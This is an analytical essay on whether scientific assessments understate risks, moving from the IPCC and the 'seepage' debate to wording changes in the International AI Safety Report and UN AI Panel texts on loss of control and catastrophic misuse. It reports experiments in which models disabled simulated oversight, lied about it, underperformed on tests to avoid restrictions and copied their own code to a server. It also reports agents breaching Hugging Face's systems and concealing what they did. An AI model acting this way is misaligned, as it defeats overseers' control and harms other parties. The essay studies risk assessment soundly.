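Their example is the slower warming in the years after 1998, which opponents of climate policy called a "pause". Scientists wrote many articles about it, and leading journals devoted special issues to it. The IPCC's 2013 report called it a "hiatus", even though the German government had strong concerns that the word was misleading. Yet in the 15 years up to 2007, warming had exceeded the long-term trend by more than it fell short during the "pause". Lewandowsky and his colleagues knew of no similar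 rush to explain the faster warming.

Richard Betts, head of climate impacts at Britain's Met Office, disagreed. He said that scientists had studied short-term variability a good deal in the 1990s, and that the rapid warming after 1992 hadn't needed much explanation because the cooling effect of the Mount Pinatubo eruption was wearing off. King, who reported on the dispute for the news site Climate Home, quotes Betts as saying that British scientists who talked about the pause did not avoid discussing the risks of severe warming. They were also writing papers and holding conferences about warming of more than 4°C.

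Betts doubted that stereotype threat or pluralistic ignorance applied in Britain, where most politicians and members of the public accept climate science. He called the argument "just supposition" in a comment on a hostile blog post (Sou, 2015, *Seeps and SCAMS Part III*). He noted that nobody had traced the words "pause" and "hiatus" to their first use.

Lewandowsky replied in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"* that Betts had the wrong period in mind, because the paper was about 1992 to 2007, and that Pinatubo couldn't explain all of that period. He also quoted papers on the pause that opened by treating a decade or so without much warming as a puzzle. One described it as "challenging the prevailing view that anthropogenic forcing causes climate warming". His co-author James Risbey said climate scientists used to think it laughable to expect temperature to rise in step with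 carbon dioxide. But Lewandowsky granted that all the papers concluded that warming would continue, and that he and Betts disagreed mainly about semantics and scientists' motives.

The quotations are good evidence that some scientists had begun to write differently about short-term fluctuations, but weaker evidence of why they did. A scientist may open a paper with a puzzle because editors like puzzles, because journalists keep asking about it, or because the models had projected more warming than occurred. None of the papers concluded that global warming was less real, so the critics seem to have influenced what scientists discussed more than how much danger they reported.

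Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes (2015) called the slowdown a routine fluctuation in *The "Pause" in Global Warming*, but other climate scientists thought it deserved study in its own right. The following year, John Fyfe and ten co-authors replied that warming had not stopped but that the slowdown was real. Curry (2016) pointed out that the co-authors included Michael Mann and Benjamin Santer. Few climate scientists have been attacked more than those two, so they were hardly naive about their critics. Lewandowsky could answer that seepage affects even scientists who reject the critics' arguments. But then almost any interest in the slowdown would fit the theory, so the theory needs a different test.

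Scientists do not study only the slowdowns. After the record heat of the past few years, they published a series of papers on whether warming has accelerated, including the one by Foster and Rahmstorf. But the standard of evidence seems to have been higher for an acceleration than for a slowdown. Foster and Rahmstorf write in their abstract, which a commenter posted on Skeptical Science, that earlier work had not established an acceleration with 95% confidence. In some of the papers Lewandowsky quoted, scientists simply stated that temperatures had not risen since a chosen year, in one case the exceptionally hot 1998. This difference in standards is better evidence of seepage than the number of papers is.

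### Speaking with one voice

In the 2019 book *Discerning Experts*, Oppenheimer, Oreskes and five colleagues put more weight on scientists' wish to speak with one voice. They studied assessments of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet, and found that scientists looked for statements everyone could accept because they worried that governments would mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing.

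Publishing only what every author accepts can make a report too mild even if none of them is timid. Suppose five authors agree that the sea will rise by at least 30 centimetres, but the highest rises they think possible are 60, 70, 90, 150 and 200 centimetres. The range they all accept is 30 to 60 centimetres, although their upper limits average 114. The same rule would cut off the low end if the authors agreed about the worst case and disagreed about the best, but climate scientists often disagree most about the worst cases.

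West Antarctica partly fits. The people O'Reilly and her colleagues interviewed never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, but the 2007 summary gave the lack of consensus about rapid ice flow as a reason for leaving it out. Authors can leave a number out of a report because they disagree about it, even if nobody pressured them.

Critics may still have had an indirect influence, because scientists who hide their disagreements to keep critics from exploiting them are responding to those critics. But these scientists fear looking uncertain, and that fear could lead them to overstate a danger as easily as understate it.

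### How cautious is the IPCC's wording?

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, tried to measure the IPCC's caution by counting its official, italicized terms for confidence and likelihood in the physical-science volume of the 2013 report. They found 3,191 uses, of which 1,979 expressed confidence and 1,212 likelihood. They counted opposite terms such as "likely" and "unlikely" together because both express the same degree of certainty.

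In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were between "low" and "medium", and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The highest grades of certainty made up at most 8% of the terms in any part of the report. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative" and attribute it to the IPCC's guidelines, the complexity of the research, and politically motivated challenges.

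The count doesn't show that the wording was weaker than the evidence. A report on unsettled research ought to contain many findings of middling certainty, and IPCC authors can state the best-established findings as plain facts, without the terms being counted. Under the guidelines, authors are also supposed to report unlikely but harmful outcomes. The 2013 report, for example, called a climate sensitivity above 6°C "very unlikely", with "medium confidence". Including such a risk may make the report look more cautious by this measure, even though readers learn more about the danger.

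A better test would check how many of the statements proved correct. If 97 of 100 findings marked "likely" did, scientists should have used a stronger word for most of them.

The complexity of the research could explain much of the mild wording, even if politics played no part. In a University of Adelaide press release, co-author Corey Bradshaw says the IPCC tends to be conservative because uncertainty accumulates across the parts of the problem. If a conclusion depends on four independent findings, each 90% certain ("very likely" in IPCC terms), the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 65.6%. That is just below the IPCC's 66% threshold for "likely". *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* also puts the difficulties of climate science ahead of social and political influences.

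The count also provides a rough test of whether government approval weakened the summary's language. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.3 in the summary, which governments approve line by line. The averages in the rest of the report, on both scales, were between 3.1 and 3.5. So governments don't seem to have weakened the summary's language overall, though they may have removed particular findings, which an average wouldn't show.

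Another study found that the IPCC wrote more cautiously than climate sceptics did in a report of their own. Its co-author Srdan Medimorec suggested in a University of Waterloo press release that the charged political atmosphere may have made climate scientists careful. But people who write a report to attack a consensus have their own reasons to sound certain. Comparing the IPCC with scientific assessments of less political subjects would be a better test of that explanation.

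### Do scientists report holding back?

Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, told Lewandowsky that people had attacked him for his public statements and that he couldn't help thinking this "causes me to water down what I say". This is direct testimony of the effect, but it concerns only his own public statements, and he volunteered it in support of the paper. Kevin Trenberth, an IPCC lead author, said that campaigns of denial do a different harm, because scientists end up debunking false claims when they could be doing useful research.

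Lauri, Mauranen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Experiences of Silencing and Exterior Pressure among Climate and Atmospheric Scientists*, surveyed their own institute at the University of Helsinki. Of the 55 people who replied, 13 had experienced pressure or attempts to silence them, and some of the 13 responded by censoring themselves. Most of the pressure came from other academics, and only a few cases involved the government, companies or social media.

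Only about a fifth of the staff answered, and those who had experienced pressure may have been more likely to do so. If none of the others had experienced it, the true share would be about 5% rather than 24%. The survey also covered only one institute, in a country where much of the argument is about forestry.

Some scientists also ridiculed climate scientists who had told the *Guardian* how frightened they were, according to Slashdot's *Climate scientists respond to attacks on objectivity*, which reproduces part of the newspaper's report. This fits Brysse and colleagues' argument that scientists punish each other for showing emotion.

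The closest thing to a secret ballot of IPCC authors is an anonymous survey that *Nature* sent in September 2021 to the 233 living authors and review editors who worked on the latest physical-science volume. YouGov's *Most climate scientists expect catastrophe* compared the respondents' answers with those of the American public. The headline doesn't show that the scientists are gloomier than their reports, because the reports project what will happen under a given path of emissions, while a scientist who expects catastrophe may simply expect governments to fail to cut emissions. Of the scientists who answered, 66% said they engaged in advocacy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that climate scientists are too frightened to speak.

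### Which explanation fits best?

Missing physics is the best-supported explanation for the IPCC's low numbers. The errors were largest for ice, which the models represented badly, and the IPCC raised its sea-level projections in 2013 after it included faster changes in the ice sheets. Accusations of alarmism had become more frequent by then. In 2009 someone stole and published emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and soon afterwards the IPCC had to admit its mistake about Himalayan glaciers. The IPCC raised its projections despite these attacks, which suggests that fear of attack was not controlling the numbers.

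Missing physics doesn't fully explain the caution, because the IPCC authors could have published a wide range in 2007 and chose not to. O'Reilly's study gives some support to three other explanations: the difficulty of agreeing on a number, the rules about new research and the way the IPCC had organised the work. Scientific norms probably contributed too, but the study provides little direct evidence of this.

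Accusations of alarmism are more likely to have affected scientists' language and public statements than their projections. The 2013 report that raised the sea-level projections also adopted the word "hiatus". Dessler says he waters down his statements, and NASA became warier of press releases. Lewandowsky told Inside Climate News that scientists "are reticent to begin with" and that fear of being called alarmists "adds to their reticence". That modest claim is plausible, but nobody has yet documented a case in which IPCC authors lowered a projection because critics had called them alarmists.

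Showing that accusations of alarmism caused the caution would require evidence from before and after the accusations. Researchers could compare scientists' anonymous risk estimates with the ones they publish under their names, in two similar fields, before and after one field is accused of alarmism. Suppose the published estimates in both fields are at first 10% below the private ones, and the gap later grows to 25% in the accused field and 12% in the other. The accusations would then account for about 13 percentage points of the understatement, since the gap would probably have grown by 2 points anyway.

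An experiment could test this more quickly. Researchers could give several hundred climate scientists the same evidence about an ice sheet, show a randomly chosen half a newspaper article that calls their field alarmist, and then ask everyone for a summary for ministers and a private estimate of the risk. If the half who read the article wrote milder summaries but gave the same private estimates as the others, the article would have changed what they were willing to say but not what they believed.

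## Has the wording on loss of control softened?

Nobody has run such an experiment on the people who assess AI for governments, so the main evidence is how their published wording has changed.

Loss of control means, roughly, that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Bengio's team wrote about it in the interim edition of May 2024, the first full edition (*International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, 2025) and the edition of February 2026. The team also published two short updates, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) in October 2025 and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) in November. The UN AI Panel published its preliminary report in July 2026 and its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September.

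The wording has softened in some respects and strengthened in others. After 2025, Bengio's team described the likelihood of loss of control more weakly, but by then its descriptions of the worst outcome and of current systems' abilities were stronger than in 2024. In the table, the row for the updates covers Bengio's forewords, and the last row is based on the UN panel's press release about its brief.

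| Text | Definition | Likelihood | Worst outcome | What current systems can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some AI systems | Implausible, likely or "low-likelihood", depending on the expert | Hypothetical catastrophic harm | "No significant loss of control risk" |
| Bengio, January 2025 | AI outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control" | Implausible, likely or "modest-likelihood" | "Marginalisation or extinction of humanity" | "Rudimentary versions" of some relevant abilities, too weak for loss of control |
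| Bengio, October 2025, and Bengio, November 2025 | None | None | None | Work autonomously "for longer periods" |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | AI outside anyone's control, with regaining it "extremely costly or impossible" | Implausible, or "sufficiently likely" to "merit attention" | "Marginalisation or extinction of humanity" | "Early signs of relevant capabilities", too weak for loss of control |
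| UN AI Panel, July 2026 | No formal definition | Risk "grows significantly" as systems gain agency | "Catastrophic outcomes" | "No scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions |
| UN AI Panel, September 2026 | Humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system | No prediction of severe loss of control | Severe loss of control, without details | "No assurance" that humans can reliably control AI agents today |

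### A weaker phrase for the likelihood

In January 2025, Bengio's team described three groups of experts. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it "likely to occur", and some saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. A year later, the team described only two groups. Some experts considered loss-of-control scenarios implausible, and others considered them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity".

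Readers learn much less from the new phrase. Suppose three experts put the chance of losing control at 0.1%, 5% and 70%. Readers of the 2025 sentence would learn that at least one expert thinks it will probably happen. They couldn't learn this from the 2026 sentence, because its wording covers both the 5% and the 70% estimates and would still be accurate if the highest estimate fell to 7%.

"Sufficiently likely" could describe even a tiny chance. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8 million lives, which would merit attention.

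The team also became vaguer about timing. In the 2025 summary, experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was within "the next several years", and the most worried group thought it likely. In the full section, the team added that AI was unlikely to gain the necessary abilities within several years unless it advanced extremely rapidly, in which case nobody could rule it out. In 2026 the team said only that the timeline "remains uncertain".

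The change is even greater in the executive summary, the only part that many people read. The 2025 summary included all three opinions about likelihood, but the 2026 summary's paragraph on loss of control included none. It described current systems as lacking the necessary abilities but improving.

Some of the vocabulary is calmer too. The 2025 edition listed ten abilities that might help an AI system escape control, including "scheming", which meant finding ways to achieve goals by evading oversight. The 2026 list has seven, and the closest to "scheming" is "oversight evasion". The newer term may simply be more accurate, since the 2025 team had warned that words like "scheming" evoke human thought. The 2025 team also quoted a founding figure of modern machine learning who thinks AI "could displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. The 2026 writers mention, without quoting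 anyone, that some people may consider less human control desirable.

The weaker wording could have ordinary explanations. The executive summary shrank from ten pages to three, which required heavy cuts. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl had also succeeded Daniel Privitera as lead writers, and new writers rephrase things. Some experts may have changed their minds. The influence of sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor is a less convincing explanation, because both also contributed to the 2025 edition, which used the word "likely". Without the drafts and the reviewers' comments, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, or whether the writers were worried about seeming alarmist.

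### Stronger language about the worst outcome

The wording grew stronger between 2024 and 2025. In the 2024 interim edition, Bengio's team wrote that some experts saw loss of control as a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved consideration. In 2025 the team changed this to "modest-likelihood". "Modest" sounds higher than "low", but the team has no agreed scale for such words, so either could mean 5%.

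The change in how the team wrote about extinction is clearer. In 2024 the section on loss of control mentioned extinction only by quoting a public statement that several hundred AI researchers had signed. The team noted that the statement didn't explicitly refer to loss of control, and argued that people could permanently lose control of some AI systems without a catastrophe. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

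The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 opened its section on loss of control by warning that some experts take seriously the possibility of "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The 2026 edition kept that phrase and added that some experts find extinction plausible, while others think AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

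So the team has become less likely to leave out an unlikely but terrible outcome, which is one kind of understatement. But the summary's paragraph on loss of control doesn't mention extinction in either full edition, so readers have to reach page 100 of the 2025 edition or page 76 of the 2026 edition to learn how bad some experts think loss of control could be.

The team's description of current systems also became more worrying. In 2024 it called the risk of losing control of them "negligible". In 2025 it reported "rudimentary versions" of some relevant abilities, partly because an outside evaluation had found that OpenAI's o1 model could scheme in simple ways. The October update added that AI systems could now work autonomously for longer, which made overseeing them harder. In November Bengio wrote that companies had better ways to train and monitor their models but that "significant gaps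 remain".

The February 2026 wording, "early signs", therefore differs slightly from the 2025 wording and greatly from the 2024 wording. All three editions, however, concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control.

The section on loss of control grew from just under 5% of the main text in 2024 to just over 5% in 2025 and just over 6% in 2026. Page counts are a crude measure, and the 2026 share rose partly because the writers dropped other subjects, such as copyright and privacy. But a team trying to avoid loss of control could have cut that section too.

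### Did the wording keep up with the evidence?

Wording that stays the same can become too weak if the evidence grows. In 2024 much of the evidence was mathematical. Researchers had shown that many idealised AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) would resist being switched off if their planning was advanced enough, because they couldn't achieve their goals once they were off. But most of this work assumed that an agent's goal was chosen at random, while real developers have a good deal of influence over the goals.

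By 2026 Bengio and colleagues could cite experiments on real models. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told was its own code to a new server.

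The more surprising these results were, the more they should have raised anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that AI of this kind will prove dangerously hard to control. The expert would expect such results 90% of the time if the danger is real, and 60% of the time if it isn't, because researchers designed the experiments to provoke this behaviour. By Bayes' rule, the results should raise the estimate to 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 27%. If the expert expected them only 10% of the time from controllable AI, the same calculation gives 69%.

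Either way the estimate rises, so the wording on likelihood should have grown stronger by 2026, or at least stayed as strong, unless other evidence was reassuring. The writers did note that models which misbehaved in these experiments usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and that agents still lost track of longer tasks. But the evidence as a whole does not seem to justify dropping "likely", which described what some experts believed. This is the best sign of softening in the series, though it rests on one phrase.

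### The UN panel's stronger words

The UN AI Panel's texts are separate documents from the Safety Report, so if the panel leaves out something that Bengio's team included, that doesn't mean anyone deleted it. The two bodies are not independent, however, since Bengio also co-chairs the panel and its July report repeatedly cites the 2026 Safety Report.

In July the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was blunter than Bengio's team had been about the means of controlling AI. Its summary states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI "are lacking", while the main text says more mildly that they "remain underdeveloped". By contrast, critics suspect that governments make the IPCC's summaries milder than the underlying reports when they edit them.

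The July report is less informative about the size of the risk. The panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, but did not state how large it was to begin with. A risk that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% is still small. The report gives no range of expert opinion on likelihood and does not mention human extinction. The "catastrophic outcomes" it mentions could come from people misusing AI as well as from losing control of it. The panel also had to cover jobs, languages and children's rights, among other topics, and gave loss of control a few paragraphs.

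The September brief goes further. According to a press release from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", so some of the wording may still change.

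The UN panel also used a broader definition. Suppose an AI agent gets loose in a hospital's computers, and the only way to stop it is to close the hospital for a month. This is not a loss of control under the 2025 definition, because there is a clear path to regaining control, but it is under the 2026 definition if a month's closure counts as "extremely costly". Now suppose the agent runs loose for a weekend before engineers notice and shut it down on Monday at little cost. Only the UN panel's definition might cover this, since nobody could reliably direct or stop the agent for two days.

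Some of the apparent strengthening between February and September may therefore come from applying the same term to less severe events. The definition matters even more for judging what happened in between.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between May and July 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

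In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a loss of control would require AI systems with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. The UN panel's September brief uses almost the same three factors, and the panel found that they were all present in this incident.

Several of the February edition's reassurances now look out of date. One heading in the section on loss of control reads "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible". The edition also says that models had kept themselves running against people's wishes only in certain laboratory settings, and only in limited ways, and that models showing dangerous behaviour usually failed or got caught. In July the agents' main attack built up over several days, and OpenAI took another week after the peak to discover that its agents were behind it.

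The February statements may still have been strong enough when Bengio's team wrote them. The team used evidence published before December 2025, about five months before the first activities that led to the breach. At that time, leading agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented incident", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A company has an obvious motive to call its own failure unforeseeable, but no one has pointed to an earlier breach of this kind that Bengio's team overlooked.

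The incident was also far less serious than the scenarios in the February Safety Report. Once OpenAI knew what was happening, regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The Safety Report explicitly set aside cases in which AI merely behaves in ways nobody intended, and concentrated on severe ones. The incident doesn't contradict its conclusion that current systems could not cause a *severe* loss of control, but it does cast doubt on its supporting claims about what agents could do on their own.

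A cut-off date for evidence does more harm in AI than in most sciences because the abilities of the best AI systems almost always increase. A report that stops collecting evidence in December will almost always understate what AI can do by the time people read it. The deadline for the IPCC's 2007 report, by contrast, could have delayed good news as easily as bad.

One can estimate how far AI agents advance after the cut-off from the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Bengio and colleagues gave the average doubling time since 2019 as seven months. In July the UN AI Panel published a chart in which the doubling time since October 2024 had fallen to 4.6 months. At that rate, the tasks would be about 1.35 times as long (2^(2/4.6)) after the two months between the cut-off and publication, nearly three times as long by July 2026, and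 about eight times as long by February 2027, when the edition will be a year old.

Bengio started the updates because, he wrote, the field moves "too quickly for a single yearly publication". Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced much better test results from a new model, o3, so Bengio added a note telling readers that AI had gained abilities since the writing ended. The contents page of the 2026 edition lists no such note. "Not yet feasible as of November 2025" would have been just as accurate as "not yet feasible", and it would have shown readers that the statement could soon become outdated.

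### Was the September brief too alarming?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the UN panel's account of the incident treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about AI. They ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it presented it as a problem with AI agents in particular. They worry that talk of abstract "loss of control" distracts from established ways of holding companies liable for harm.

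If they are right, the September wording is too strong and is the wrong standard for judging what Bengio's team wrote in February. A company that leaves a dangerous machine unguarded is responsible for what happens, however clever the machine is.

The panel had partly anticipated this objection. Its press release first gives the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" as overlooked basic cybersecurity, then turns to the "more insidious and grave concern" about how companies train agents. The two explanations are compatible. Poor security gave the agents an opportunity, but a system that needed step-by-step human direction to act would not have used it. Tucker and colleagues describe the agents as having intruded on another party's systems, so even on their account, agents had become more capable than a reader of the February edition would have supposed.

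The two sides disagree more about the agents' tendencies than about their abilities. The panel concluded that the agents were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their developers did not intend. One incident can't show whether this came from how companies train AI in general or was peculiar to this test. Better security might be enough if it was peculiar to the test, but if general training methods caused it, similar incidents will probably follow even at companies with good security.

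### What the co-chairs say in their own names

The chairs of these bodies have sometimes sounded more worried than the texts they oversaw. In February 2026, the Safety Report called long-term autonomous operation not yet feasible. On 20 February, Bengio spoke on a panel about the report. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he singled out the rapid rise of agents that can work for extended periods, use passwords and other credentials, and go on the internet, all with less human oversight. These are close to the conditions that made the later incident possible.

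The contrast between Bengio's talk and the report is weaker than it looks, because Digital Watch summarized the talk rather than quoting him. "Extended periods" could also mean hours in a talk and weeks in a report about permanently losing control of AI. The report also described agents' growing independence as a danger. Still, someone who heard Bengio that day would probably have been more worried about agents than someone who read only the report's summary.

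The panel had found that the risk factors came together in one incident. Bengio went a little further in September, saying in a remark quoted in the press release that this was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals" and that it raised serious questions about how companies train AI agents.

His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, was blunter when the panel published its July report, which does not mention extinction. She said the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high", according to Global Issues' *'The science is here'* (2026).

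A group that publishes only what nearly all its members accept would produce gaps like these. Fear of critics explains them less well, at least for the co-chairs, since people afraid of being called doomers don't usually tell reporters that the human species is in danger. Some of the other 38 members may be more cautious because they fear criticism, or because they think the danger is smaller.

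## Has the wording on catastrophic misuse softened?

Catastrophic misuse means deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, mainly through biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. Bengio's team has mostly used stronger wording about it since 2024, while its wording on the likelihood of losing control of AI has become vaguer. The wording has strengthened most clearly on cyberattacks. On biological weapons, the team reported more worrying facts in 2026 than in 2025 but drew slightly more cautious conclusions from them.

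| Text | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | How much AI helps "remains unclear"; no assessment of chemical weapons | "No substantial evidence yet" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks |
| Bengio, January 2025 | "Growing evidence" that AI lowers some barriers | "Growing but currently limited risks" |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Developers "could not exclude" that new models would help novices | "Strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI |
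| UN AI Panel, July 2026 | AI "may allow novice private actors" to misuse biotechnology | AI can find flaws that threaten critical infrastructure "if they fell in the wrong hands" |

### From "unclear" to "could not exclude"

In May 2024, Bengio wrote that AI did not present "a clear current threat" in biology. Few researchers had by then measured uplift, the extra success people have with AI compared with, say, the internet alone, and their results were mixed. Nobody had tested whether AI helped people with practical laboratory work. His team did not assess chemical weapons because there was too little research, not because it judged the danger to be small.

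The tone had changed by January 2025, when Bengio reported "growing evidence" that AI was lowering some barriers to both kinds of weapon, for experts as well as novices. Much of the new evidence came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, in which evaluators rated o1's plans above those of people with relevant doctorates 72% of the time. OpenAI raised its assessment of the biological risk from "low" to "medium". But it had not tested whether o1 was useful to novices, and the team pointed out that a novice with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

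The October 2025 update listed biological risks among the areas where recent advances had created new challenges. In the summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they "could not exclude" that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

Three companies described the risk of catastrophic misuse differently. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as "High capability", but called this a precaution and said it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic's tests had not definitively shown that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, but Anthropic applied them anyway because it couldn't rule out that further testing would show this. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk.

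This sounds more alarming than anything in the 2025 edition, but it reports what companies decided, and would be accurate even if they were being too careful. The team's own conclusions became milder. In 2025 it wrote that the evidence suggested AI "amplifies weapons risks", but in 2026 it wrote of "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI adds to the risk and called the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed".

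That wording was fair. In one study, AI without the usual safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks that stood in for steps towards obtaining a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models. Researchers have to use harmless stand-ins because a realistic test might break national security laws or weapons treaties. Governments also keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

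The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used stronger language about the possible outcome. In its July summary, it warned that AI abilities were advancing faster than the methods for managing their risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first example was that novices acting privately might use AI maliciously in areas including fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and biotechnology. The list doesn't show which of these the panel thinks could be catastrophic. Fraud is common and rarely catastrophic, unlike an engineered epidemic. The panel mentions biological threats only briefly in the main text, as something recent evaluation standards highlight.

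### What a trial with 153 novices can show

In January 2025, Bengio's team noted that nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work with AI instructions, and that this left the credibility of the risk open to "substantial debate". Hong and colleagues published such a test in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In their randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

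The trial assigned access to AI at random, so it is better evidence than a comparison between people who choose to use AI and people who don't. It also tested what people could do rather than a model's knowledge. In another study that Bengio and colleagues cited, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting written laboratory procedures. The trial was large enough that it would probably have detected the effect if AI had enabled novices to work like experts, as someone who knew only the o3 result might expect.

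The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Suppose 10% of people without AI and 12% of those with AI complete all the tasks in a trial of the same size. With about 76 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly −8 to +12 percentage points. That result would be consistent with AI making people somewhat worse at the tasks or more than doubling their success rate, from 10% to 22%.

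Very rare successes are even harder to study. If AI raised a novice's chance of completing a much harder project from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the danger from novices would triple, but a trial of 153 people would have about a 74% chance of recording no successes in either group. Bengio's team recognised part of this problem in 2024, when it noted doubts about whether statistical significance is a good measure of a model's risk.

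A trial with novices also doesn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from a good plan. Bengio's team pointed out in 2025 that "novice" means any member of the public in some tests and someone with a degree in a specific field in others.

Most importantly, the models were from mid-2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower threshold, which concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). It judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

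These ratings are consistent with the trial's results. The trial measured what a group of people achieved with older models, but a company decides how to treat a new model before anyone knows what people will do with it.

### "We found no effect" and "we could not rule it out"

In the invented trial above, the researchers could truthfully write both that they found no significant effect of AI and that they couldn't rule out a doubling of the success rate. One newspaper might then report that AI doesn't help bioterrorists, and another that AI could double the threat.

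When AI companies say they couldn't rule out a danger, they are usually referring to tests of the model. These tests can be much better at showing that a model is safe than at showing that it is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model could coach a novice through a dangerous project. A model that could do this would certainly pass an exam in laboratory knowledge, and a model that couldn't would pass half the time. If the model fails, the company can rule out the danger. If it passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. The company then can't rule out the danger, even though the model probably doesn't pose it.

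As models improved, tests for dangerous capabilities seem to have become less useful for telling dangerous models from others. In 2025 Bengio's team wrote that rapid progress on such tests made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". Once every new model passes, only harder tests or experiments with people can tell them apart.

The two phrases also imply different burdens of proof. A company that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger treats the model as dangerous until someone shows otherwise, while someone who objects that no study has found an effect treats it as safe by default. The trial by Hong and colleagues could satisfy the objector without satisfying the company. The two may agree on the probability of disaster, since someone who puts it at 1% could reasonably take either position, depending on how bad the disaster would be and how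 much the safeguards cost.

Neither phrase gives a probability, though. "We could not rule it out" is as true of a 0.1% risk as of a 50% risk. People who are already worried tend to take it as an admission, while others tend to think the company found nothing.

Bengio was more balanced in his note on o3 in the 2025 edition, where he wrote that there was no information "to confirm nor rule out" major new risks. In the 2026 summary, the team kept only the half about not ruling out a danger, which made the shorter text more alarming. They left OpenAI's remark about the lack of "definitive evidence" to a box more than 50 pages later.

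### Cyberattacks

The wording on cyberattacks strengthened steadily. In 2024, AI could hack a very insecure website but could not carry out attacks with many steps. In January 2025, Bengio's team described state-sponsored hackers as "actively exploring" AI. Unaided models couldn't solve any test problem that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes, and experts were still essential.

By the 2026 edition, the team could cite a real intrusion that an AI company had reported in November 2025. The attacker used the company's models to automate 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for the main decisions. The team added that nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish. The later OpenAI–Hugging Face breach was not misuse, because no attacker directed the agents.

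Bengio's team was more careful about how much harm AI had caused. Attacks had increased, but some of the increase might reflect better detection. The team thought AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or money. It judged that AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords was probably secondary to other causes. So "strong evidence" applies to attackers' use of AI, not to any resulting increase in damage.

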